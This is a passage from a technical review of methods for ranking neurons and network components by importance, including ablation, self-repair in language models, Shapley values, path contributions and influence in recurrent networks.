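where M(x) is the output of the intact network, M(x, a) is its output with the neuron fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No method that chooses its replacement without regard to the current input can do less damage on average. If the method draws replacements at random, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Any damage beyond the optimal figure therefore comes from the replacement value and not from the lost information. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

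They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people and end just before the name of the one who receives something. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 11.1 percent as much as zero ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage the usual methods measure on this task comes from spoofing.

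The choice of ablation method also changes the ranking. Li and Janson compared rankings from several methods with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is not ground truth, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.91 means the zero and optimal rankings must differ noticeably from each other. These components are much larger than single neurons, so the figures may not apply to them.

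Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for every neuron, and even the best constant may still carry some misleading information, as Li and Janson acknowledge. It also measures only how much the network relies on changes in a neuron's activation from one input to another. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every input scores zero, because the best replacement is 5, even if the network fails when the activation is set to 0. That score is right for someone who wants to prune the neuron and add its fixed contribution to the next layer, but a neuroscientist who wants to predict the effect of silencing a cell needs the zero ablation score instead.

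### Neurons that cover for one another

Even with a perfect replacement value, single ablation misses neurons that can stand in for each other, like A and B in the earlier example. Training can produce such groups through dropout, a common method that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by copying the same information into several units, but that training would favour only as many copies as the dropout rate required.

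To test this, they trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Some networks learned from correct labels, and others had to memorise random ones. All of them lost little training accuracy until the fraction of removed units reached the dropout rate. After that, accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised random labels. These networks depended heavily on their units as a group, but removing one unit at a time would have shown almost none of that dependence.

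Cumulative ablation reveals such groups by removing neurons one after another without restoring them. Amjad and colleagues used it to test three ways of scoring a neuron. They reduced each activation to on or off, then calculated the neuron's entropy (how much it varies across inputs), its mutual information with the class (how much information it gives about the correct class), and the largest difference between its behaviour on one class and its behaviour overall. They compared ranked removals with random ones, as is usual, but started from each end of the ranking in turn, because removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less harm than removing random ones. They averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks for each setting.

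When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit classifier together, mutual information failed this test. Removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than removing random ones, especially in networks trained with dropout. This happened because neurons in the first layer detect general features and individually reveal little about the class, but the second layer cannot work without them. When the researchers ranked each layer separately, mutual information generally passed the test in networks with ReLU neurons. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

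Amjad and colleagues use this to explain the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. It can only be part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at individual layers and still found no positive relation. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input during training, may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks trained with it.

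The scores were also unreliable in networks with sigmoid neurons (whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1) and in layers with a lot of redundancy. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which has 500 neurons, about 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify. Many different groups of neurons could evidently support classification, so no ranking of individual neurons could identify the ones the network needed.

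Mutual information and single ablation tend to fail in opposite cases. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each have zero mutual information with the class, although the class is 1 exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Mutual information misses both neurons, but single ablation finds them because removing either one makes the class impossible to recover. When two neurons have identical, highly informative activity, both score high on mutual information, but single ablation can rank both low if one is enough for the layers above.

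One remedy is to rescore the remaining neurons after each removal. Zhou and colleagues did this for individual classes, each time removing the unit whose loss most lowered accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. But this greedy procedure still picks one unit at a time, so it can miss a pair of units that lowers accuracy only when both are removed. The effects of two removals can also cancel, as they did in a network trained to play Space Invaders.

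### Later layers that compensate

In language models, the effect of an ablation can shrink because later components change their behaviour in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another attention layer compensated. It also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, so they are not simply an adaptation to having parts removed during training.

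Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later responded to the head, removing it would lower the logit by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

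If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation score would then show less than half of the head's direct contribution.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, whose divisor grows with the length of the residual stream. A useful head often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then with no other response

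change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

When a head was removed, LayerNorm made up for around 30 percent of its direct effect on average in many layers, measured on the 2 percent of tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They give no single figure for all self-repair because it varies too much. For the same head, self-repair can be almost absent on one token and larger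 than the original effect on another, in which case removing the head improves the prediction.

The replacement value also affects how often the divisor shrinks. Ablating one head in the small language model Pythia-160M shrank the divisor on about 91 percent of these tokens with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

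Another part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons that compensated most varied from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

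Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that nothing switches on when a component disappears. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the dose on these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer. Within the range of natural activations, the contribution was close to a straight line:

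contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ is the strength of its response to them. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so they oppose the core neurons even without an ablation, and ablating the core neurons only removes what they were opposing. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.

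LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in this experiment. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because swapping in an activation from a partner statement does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so their result may not hold for self-repair in general.

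A different experiment suggests that some compensation is less direct. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks the effects of removing the first ten of a set of retrieval heads, one at a time, from the larger Pythia-410M. Copy-suppression heads, which normally push down the token that other heads promote, became almost inactive by the tenth removal, much as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, while backup heads contributed more. But when the researchers left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads, the backup heads did not respond. Losing that direct input was therefore not enough to trigger the backup, which must depend on other routes through the network.

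Self-repair can change the order of components with similar scores, because the share of the effect it removes varies from one component to another. Rushing and Nanda expect the top components to stay at the top, since a few matter so much more than the rest that even a large reduction leaves them ahead. They think the main risk is that researchers may wrongly include borderline components in a circuit or wrongly leave them out.

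### Why the middle of a ranking is unstable

Borderline scores are also the most exposed to sampling noise. An ablation score is an average over test inputs, so its standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of inputs and s is the standard deviation of the change in loss across inputs. If s is 0.1 and n is 10,000, the standard error is 0.001. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.05 then stands out clearly, but two neurons with true effects of 0.0002 and 0.0004 would be ranked correctly only about 56 percent of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Separating them by two standard errors of the difference would take about two million inputs.

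Scores for single classes are even noisier because they are based on fewer images. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class for places and 50 for ImageNet. Suppose removing a unit changed the result on 5 percent of images at random, for better as often as for worse. Its true effect on every class would be zero, but by chance the largest drop would be nearly 5 points among the 365 place classes and about 10 among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The losses of 23 and 15 points from removing the bed unit are far too large to explain this way, but a 10-point drop in the worst ImageNet class would mean little without a control. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activation space instead of single units, and the drop in the worst-affected class was generally smaller.

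A simple way to see how much of a ranking is noise is to divide the test inputs at random into two halves, rank the neurons on each half and compare the results. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the expected Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is approximately

r = (variance of the true effects) / (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise in one half)

Scores from the full test set are more reliable than scores from either half. If the scores from the two halves have correlation r, the estimated reliability of the full-set scores is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.67. Repeating the random split shows how much this estimate varies.

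A single correlation can still be misleading. Suppose that 20 neurons out of 1,000 have large effects and the other 980 have none. The same 20 rank highest in both halves, so the top-20 overlap is 100 percent. The order of the other 980 is random, so the Spearman correlation over the whole list is only about 0.06. This ranking is reliable for finding the most important neurons, but not for deciding whether a neuron belongs in 300th or 600th place.

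Noise also inflates the top scores, because a neuron is more likely to rank high if its error is positive. Choosing the top neurons on half of the inputs and measuring their effects on the other half removes this bias.

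## Does removing neurons in combination give a better ranking?

Removing several neurons at once reveals cases where one neuron compensates for the loss of another, but the results are hard to turn into a ranking. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and removed neurons, and the same neuron can be vital in some and useless in others. The Shapley value, a game theory method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing a group's gains among its members, reduces these results to one number per neuron.

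### How the Shapley value works

Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are intact. Start with every neuron removed and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each neuron changes the performance by some amount when it returns. The Shapley value of neuron i is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(neurons restored before i, plus i) − v(neurons restored before i)]

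Suppose a network has four neurons, A, B, C and D. Its performance is 1 if at least one of A and B is intact, plus 0.3 if C is intact. D has no effect.

| Neuron | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

A adds 1 in the half of the orders where it returns before B and nothing in the other half, where B is already there, so its average is 0.5. B's average is also 0.5 for the same reason. Single ablation ranks C first and cannot distinguish A and B from the useless D.

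Dixit and colleagues list four properties of the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values of all neurons add up to the performance of the intact network minus that of the network with everything removed.
- Symmetry: two neurons that make the same difference to every set of other neurons get the same value.
- Null player: a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a performance measure is the sum of two others, a neuron's value is the sum of its values on those two.

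No other score has all four. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the classic proof to neurons. It begins with a measure that is 1 if every neuron in some group is intact and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside the group must get zero, and those inside must share the 1 equally. Every other performance measure is a weighted sum of measures like this one, so additivity fixes the rest. The example above can be written as

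v = I(A) + I(B) − I(A, B) + 0.3 I(C)

where I is 1 if all the neurons named are intact. A gets 1 from the first term and −0.5 from the third, which makes 0.5.

The equal split can rank neurons low even when the job they share is important. If four interchangeable neurons shared A's job instead of two, each would get 0.25 and rank below C, although the job is worth more than three times as much as C's. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others cover for them, but the section's total value is large. Shapley values therefore reduce the problem of redundancy, but neurons with many copies can still rank low.

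### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two kinds of removal in a network small enough to trace by hand. An evolutionary algorithm produced both its wiring and its weights for playing the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons are inputs that carry compressed features of two game frames, and six are outputs that each stand for one action. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. With its weights shuffled, it scored 129.

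The researchers first disabled each neuron and each connection on its own, running 512 trials of 16 games for each. Among the neurons, removing input −1 or −9 did the most harm, and removing most of the others had little effect. Disabling neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did no measurable damage, but cutting just one of them, its connection to itself, did more damage than any other single removal.

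The Shapley values were calculated from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different damaged networks. Each network played 16 games. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and input −4 had a negative value, which means that its presence lowered the score on average. Among the connections, the self-connection had the highest value. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made almost no difference.

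Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the values as shares of the score, so a neuron with a value of 80 accounts for about 23 percent of the 337 points. This assumes that a network with everything removed scores zero. The textbook definition in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) sets the value of the empty group to zero, but *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) assumes that an empty network performs at random. If the empty network here scored 148, the values would add up to 189 points and 80 would be 42 percent of them, but the neurons would stay in the same order.

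### Why a second cut restored play

The researchers explained the odd results by tracking the neurons' activity during play. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 raises its activity, and its inhibitory self-connection lowers it so that the agent can choose other actions. When the researchers cut the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive, and the agent chose "no action" so often that its score collapsed. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removed the source of the extra activity, and the agent played normally again.

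A simplified version, with 1 for normal play and 0 for failure, shows how this produces the scores:

| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

With both connections cut, play is 1. Restoring the self-connection first changes nothing, but restoring it after the input raises play from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Restoring the input first lowers play from 1 to 0, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −0.5. These values have the same signs as those Fakhar and Hilgetag found.

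Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect: one lesion causes a deficit and a further lesion reverses it. They first described it in cats. To look for other cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction for every pair of connections:

interaction = value of the pair as one unit − value of i with j removed − value of j with i removed

In the simplified version, the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1. A positive interaction, which the researchers call synergy, means that the two contribute more together than separately. For the interchangeable neurons A and B, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. In the real network, the self-connection and the input from −4 had by far the strongest synergy. The researchers also found other paradoxical effects, but the number of these is uncertain because they used only 100 orders per calculation to limit the computation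 and chose the cutoff for a notable interaction arbitrarily.

Synergy may be less common elsewhere. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes tests on 20 pairs of features (learned directions in activation space rather than neurons) in a model of gene activity. Removing both features in a pair always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, with a median ratio of 0.74. But the features in each pair belonged to the same biological pathway, which makes overlap more likely.

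### Did single ablation get neuron 0 wrong?

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing elements one at a time gave biased results and missed the most critical neuron. Whether that is fair depends on the question being asked. Single ablation tests whether the otherwise intact network needs neuron 0, and it doesn't, because it plays just as well without it. Single ablation also correctly shows that the network needs the self-connection as long as the input from −4 is there. The two results are consistent because removing the neuron also removes the input that the self-connection has to counteract.

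A neuron's Shapley value mostly reflects its effect in networks that are already missing other neurons. When neurons are restored one at a time in random order, the number of others still missing when neuron i returns is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 18. The comparison with the intact network therefore gets only one nineteenth of the weight, and more than half goes to networks that lack nine or more other neurons, which nobody uses to play the game. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) raises a similar problem for input features, whose Shapley values can depend on how a model treats inputs unlike any in its training data.

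The traced mechanism is better evidence than the Shapley values, because it shows which signal causes the failure and why a second cut prevents it. But it explains the connections' scores more fully than the neuron's. The failure occurs when only the self-connection is cut, which never happens when whole neurons are removed, because disabling neuron 0 also cuts the input from −4. In the simplified version, a neuron made up of these two connections would score zero by either method. Neuron 0 must therefore rank first because it helped in other damaged networks, which the paper does not trace.

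The researchers also computed the correlations between the activities of all the neurons, known as functional connectivity, and measured how much each single removal changed them. Removals that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, while the Shapley values were unrelated to the change. Both measurements come from the same damaged networks, and damage that disrupts play is likely to disrupt activity as well, so their agreement is not independent support for the single-removal ranking. The Shapley values come mostly from other networks, so their lack of agreement with the change in correlations does not show that they are wrong.

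Shapley values are more useful when someone intends to remove many neurons, as in pruning. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes another case, in which a network that learns a series of tasks must select neurons within a tight capacity limit.

### Image classifiers with thousands of filters

Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used mean ablation, scored the filters on half of the validation images and tested the ranking on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance. When filters were ranked by conductance, the gradient-based score of Dhamdhere and colleagues, it took about twice as many removals to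 do the same damage.

The ranking had therefore found a small group of filters that the network depends on. It is less clear whether single ablation would have found the same group. Ghorbani and Zou compared the two methods on four classes, such as zebra and carousel, after setting aside the filters most important for overall accuracy. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values harmed recognition of the class more than removing those chosen by single ablation or weight norm. But they had only 25 images per class for scoring, so accuracy on a class could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. If the single-ablation scores used the same images, many filters must have tied, and a larger sample might have reduced the difference between the methods.

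The values also depend on the performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters again by how much they helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to images to cause errors. The rank correlation between these scores and the ones based on accuracy was only 0.3. Removing the 16 filters that helped the attacker most cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images to 67 percent. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack.

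Scoring this many filters exactly is impossible, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders and used two shortcuts. They removed filters from the intact network one by one and stopped when accuracy fell below a threshold, counting the remaining filters' contributions as zero. Removing about 10 percent of the filters at random was enough to break the network, so this avoided most of the computation. They also stopped sampling a filter once its value was clearly above or below the 100th-largest value. In a smaller network, this needed 8.7 percent as many samples as plain sampling, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

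The first shortcut also affects how to interpret the ranking. Once a network has failed, no filter can make much difference, so nearly all of the differences between filters come from networks missing up to a tenth of their filters. These networks are much closer to the intact one than most of those in the Space Invaders study, but they typically still lack hundreds of filters.

Even with both shortcuts, the calculation took about 45 million passes through the network on batches of 128 images, or 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing each filter once and testing on all 25,000 scoring images would take about 3.4 million passes of the same size. Sampling error also remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from t samples is off by no more than

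√(2 ln(2/δ) · variance / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

when each contribution lies within a range of 1. With δ = 0.1 and 3,000 samples, about the number in this experiment, the second term alone is 0.0023. If the filters shared the accuracy of 74 percent equally, each would get about 0.00004. The formal guarantee can therefore identify only filters with exceptionally large values. Ghorbani and Zou consider the bound pessimistic, and the close agreement in the smaller network supports them, but it says little about how reliable the order is among ordinary filters in Inception-v3.

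### Larger parts and smaller groups

Dixit and colleagues used the same approach on units of several sizes. In digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50 percent if it had not. Without the penalty, accuracy depended on more neurons, so a short list of top neurons accounted for less of it.

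They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. An expert is one of eight alternative MLP blocks in a layer, and the model uses two of them for each token. One expert in an early layer had a far higher Shapley value than the rest. Removing it lowered average accuracy, which was 87.8 percent, by 16 percent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. Ablating that expert alone is enough to show its effect, without computing Shapley values.

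The researchers then tested the ranking, which was based on simple arithmetic, on school mathematics problems that the model answered with about 65 percent accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Dixit and colleagues do not report the effect of removing 40 experts at random, so it is hard to say how much of the drop to zero is due to the ranking. The scoring used 1,000 random orders and took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after the researchers reduced the precision of the weights to save time.

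Dixit and colleagues gave each filter in a face-generating network a separate Shapley value for every pixel. Removing a group of filters that contributed to brown hair produced blond people, and removing a group that contributed to teeth produced smiles with closed lips. The values show which part of the picture a filter affects, but Dixit and colleagues stress that they do not show how.

For a small group of neurons, researchers can avoid sampling by testing every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for six neurons that help a language model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". It measures the effect of each removal by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's output probabilities do not change. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing several that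 complemented one another could disrupt the prediction substantially. In a different group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons one at a time therefore identified the critical neuron in the second group but could not rank the members of the first. The researchers tested the first group after removing most other MLP neurons in the same six layers, so the results may differ in the full model, where other neurons could also compensate.

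Even when every combination of neurons is tested, the results can depend on which values replace the removed neurons' activations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It finds that more than one subset could be sufficient for the same answer. In one of its experiments, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

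### Is the neuron the right thing to score?

In the Space Invaders network, the score of neuron 0 hid two connections with opposite effects. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, argue that this is a general problem and that the thing to score is the path from input to output. For a path through activations a₀, a₁, …, a_L, they define

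contribution = ∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_{L−1}) ⋯ (∂a₁/∂a₀) (∂a₀/∂α) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. The formula multiplies the derivatives along a path through the network and adds up these products as the input moves. The contributions of all paths sum to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. A neuron's conductance is the sum of the contributions of the paths that pass through it.

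They compare this score with path removal in a small model that computes d = a + b − ab, where a neuron c handles the product ab. With a and b both equal to 1, the output is 1:

| Path | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a to c to d | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b to c to d | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
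| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The product requires both of its paths, so removing one path at a time counts it twice, and keeping one at a time never counts it. The Shapley values add up to the actual output, unlike the scores from either of those methods. The path contributions equal the Shapley values in this model and take far less computation, but Liu and colleagues note that the two can differ in other models.

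In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, they then looked at a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. The 16,384 paths from this neuron to that logit included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled. A low score is still correct for deciding whether to delete the neuron, but it would mislead someone who wants to change one of its connections, because the paths might then no longer cancel.

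Liu and colleagues also report that paths describe the network more sparsely than neurons do. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the paths account for half of the output, compared with nearly 10 percent of the neurons in a layer. These percentages make paths look sparser, however, because the network has about 1.6 billion of them. 0.1 percent of the paths is about 1.6 million, while 10 percent of a layer is about 13 neurons.

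The choice of baseline made only a moderate difference. When the researchers replaced the black image with a grey, white or average one, the lists of the strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 percent, though on a few images almost every path changed sign. Network size is a greater obstacle. Their search found the strongest 100,000 paths in a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it used up to 80 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-2 Small, storing the derivatives between just two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. Liu and colleagues suggest recomputing the derivatives as needed, which saves memory but takes longer.

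## How does a network's wiring decide which units have influence?

A unit's outgoing weights act directly only on its immediate targets. Those targets act on others, and in a recurrent network part of the signal comes back and goes round again. In a linear network one can add up all of these effects exactly:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + u

Here u is a constant input, and Wᵢⱼ is again the weight from unit j to unit i. This network's elements are units rather than neurons because they apply no nonlinear function.

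### Influence adds up every path

Suppose that every mode of the network decays, which means that all eigenvalues of W are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The activity then settles where h = Wh + u, and solving for h gives

h = R u, with R = (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

The entry Rᵢⱼ is the rise in unit i's steady activity when unit j receives one extra unit of input. R adds up paths of every length. The identity matrix I stands for the input itself, W contains the paths of one link, W² contains the paths of two links, and so on, with each path counted as the product of its weights.

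If the output is a weighted sum of the activities, c′h = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, then unit j's influence on it is (c′R)ⱼ. A ranking by summed outgoing weight counts only the direct connections in W, so it gives the right order only if the longer paths are weak or give the most influence to the same units.

### Ablation mixes influence with activity

To ablate unit i, one fixes its activity at zero. For the rest of the network, this is the same as giving unit i an extra input −s that exactly cancels its activity. Such an input changes unit i's own activity by −s · Rᵢᵢ, so s must equal hᵢ/Rᵢᵢ. It also changes the output by −s · (c′R)ᵢ. The output therefore drops by

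(c′R)ᵢ · hᵢ / Rᵢᵢ

The first factor is the unit's influence and the second is its activity. Dividing by Rᵢᵢ corrects for loops. Influence includes activity that returns to the unit and goes out again, but hᵢ already includes this returning activity, so without the division it would be counted twice. If the unit is fixed at a value a other than zero, hᵢ − a replaces hᵢ in the formula.

A made-up chain of three units shows how far the scores can diverge. Unit 1 feeds unit 2, and unit 2 feeds unit 3, both with weight 3. The output is the sum of the three activities.

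| Unit | Input | Activity | Outgoing weight | Influence | Drop in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.9 | 0 | 1 | 4.9 |

An extra unit of input to unit 1 adds 1 to its activity, 3 to unit 2's and 9 to unit 3's, for a total of 13. Outgoing weight ranks units 1 and 2 equally because it leaves out unit 1's indirect effect on unit 3. Ablation ranks unit 1 last because its activity is only 0.1, which leaves little to remove. Unit 3 has no outgoing links, but removing it has almost as large an effect as removing unit 2 because most of the output passes through it.

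The influence column depends only on the wiring, while the ablation column changes with the input. For example, unit 1 would rank first by ablation if its input were above 4. Two researchers who ablate the same network on different test data can therefore get different rankings even if neither makes a mistake.

### Nonlinear networks have no single answer

In a recurrent network of neurons, h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + u), the Jacobian takes the place of W. Its entries are

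Jᵢⱼ(t) = f′(zᵢ(t)) · Wᵢⱼ

where zᵢ(t) is the total input to neuron i and f′ is the slope of f at that point. For influence over several steps, one multiplies the Jacobians of those steps together, the latest on the left.

The slope belongs to the receiving neuron. For a ReLU it is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent, so a weight of 10 onto a silent neuron carries no influence at that moment. Because the activity keeps changing, each neuron has an influence for every state and every stretch of time, rather than one fixed value. (Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its influence too, as it does any gradient.)

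Theorists who study other kinds of network have run into the same dependence. *Key motifs searching in complex dynamical systems* (2024) proposes a centrality for small groups of nodes based on the inverse of the Jacobian, the nonlinear counterpart of R, and points out that the scores may change with the state, the model and its parameters. *Origins of Instability in Dynamical Systems on Undirected Networks* (2025) examines a family of models where the effect of node j on a linked node i is

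Jᵢⱼ = dᵢ^ν · dⱼ^ρ

Here d is a node's degree, and the exponents ν and ρ depend on the kind of dynamics. Node j's total effect on its neighbours is roughly dⱼ^(1+ρ) times an average over those neighbours. If ρ is 0, a node with twice as many links has about twice the immediate effect. If ρ is −1, each link weakens as the number of links grows, so a hub has no advantage.

The timing of a component's effect can matter as much as its strength. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 neurons to follow one of two noisy signals and decide whether it was positive or negative on average. They split the weight matrix of one network into components ordered by size and rebuilt it from the largest ones. With 60 components, the network chose correctly in the trials they examined. When they added the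 61st, it chose the wrong side in one type of trial. This component noticeably changed the dynamics only in the region that the activity crosses as a trial begins, but the change sent the activity towards the wrong endpoint, and the later dynamics did not correct it.

### Influence over the long run

If a disturbance lasts for many steps, the mode with the largest eigenvalue λ comes to dominate. For large t, provided that this eigenvalue stands clear of the others,

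Wᵗ ≈ λᵗ · v w′ / (w′v)

where v is the right eigenvector (Wv = λv) and w the left eigenvector (w′W = λw′). A disturbance in unit j ends up with a size proportional to wⱼ and spreads over the network in the pattern v. The left eigenvector therefore ranks units by how much they can set off, and the right one by how much they respond.

In *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics*, Klemm, Serrano and colleagues (2010) call wⱼ the dynamical influence of a node and explain its relation to degree by counting walks. The number of one-step walks that leave a node is its out-degree, so degree is the first step in calculating influence. The number of two-step walks is the sum of its targets' out-degrees, and as the walks get longer, the counts approach the eigenvector that gives each node's influence.

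They tested this by simulating an epidemic on a social network of 34 people, starting it a million times from each person. The infection rate was at the threshold where an outbreak can just sustain itself. The average outbreak size from each person had a rank correlation of 0.97 with that person's dynamical influence and 0.86 with their degree. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) notes that dynamical influence is the same as eigenvector centrality for this epidemic model. In larger networks, counting walks of two or three steps predicted outbreaks as well as the full eigenvector.

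Degree did better far from the threshold. Below it, an outbreak stays close to where it began, so only the first step matters, while above it nearly every outbreak reaches the whole network. The series for R explains the below-threshold result. When the largest eigenvalue is small, R is close to I + W, so summed weight almost fully determines a unit's influence. When the eigenvalue is close to 1, long paths dominate. A recurrent network that has to hold information for many steps needs a slowly decaying mode, and therefore an eigenvalue close to 1, so summed weight is likely to be a poor guide to influence in such networks.

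Klemm and colleagues also show that a node's influence depends heavily on the rule by which nodes interact. In one model, people copy one another's opinions. If each step picks a random link and the person at one end copies the person at the other, everyone has the same influence regardless of the wiring. If each step instead picks a random person, who copies a random neighbour, a person's influence is proportional to their degree.

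### Signals that grow before they fade

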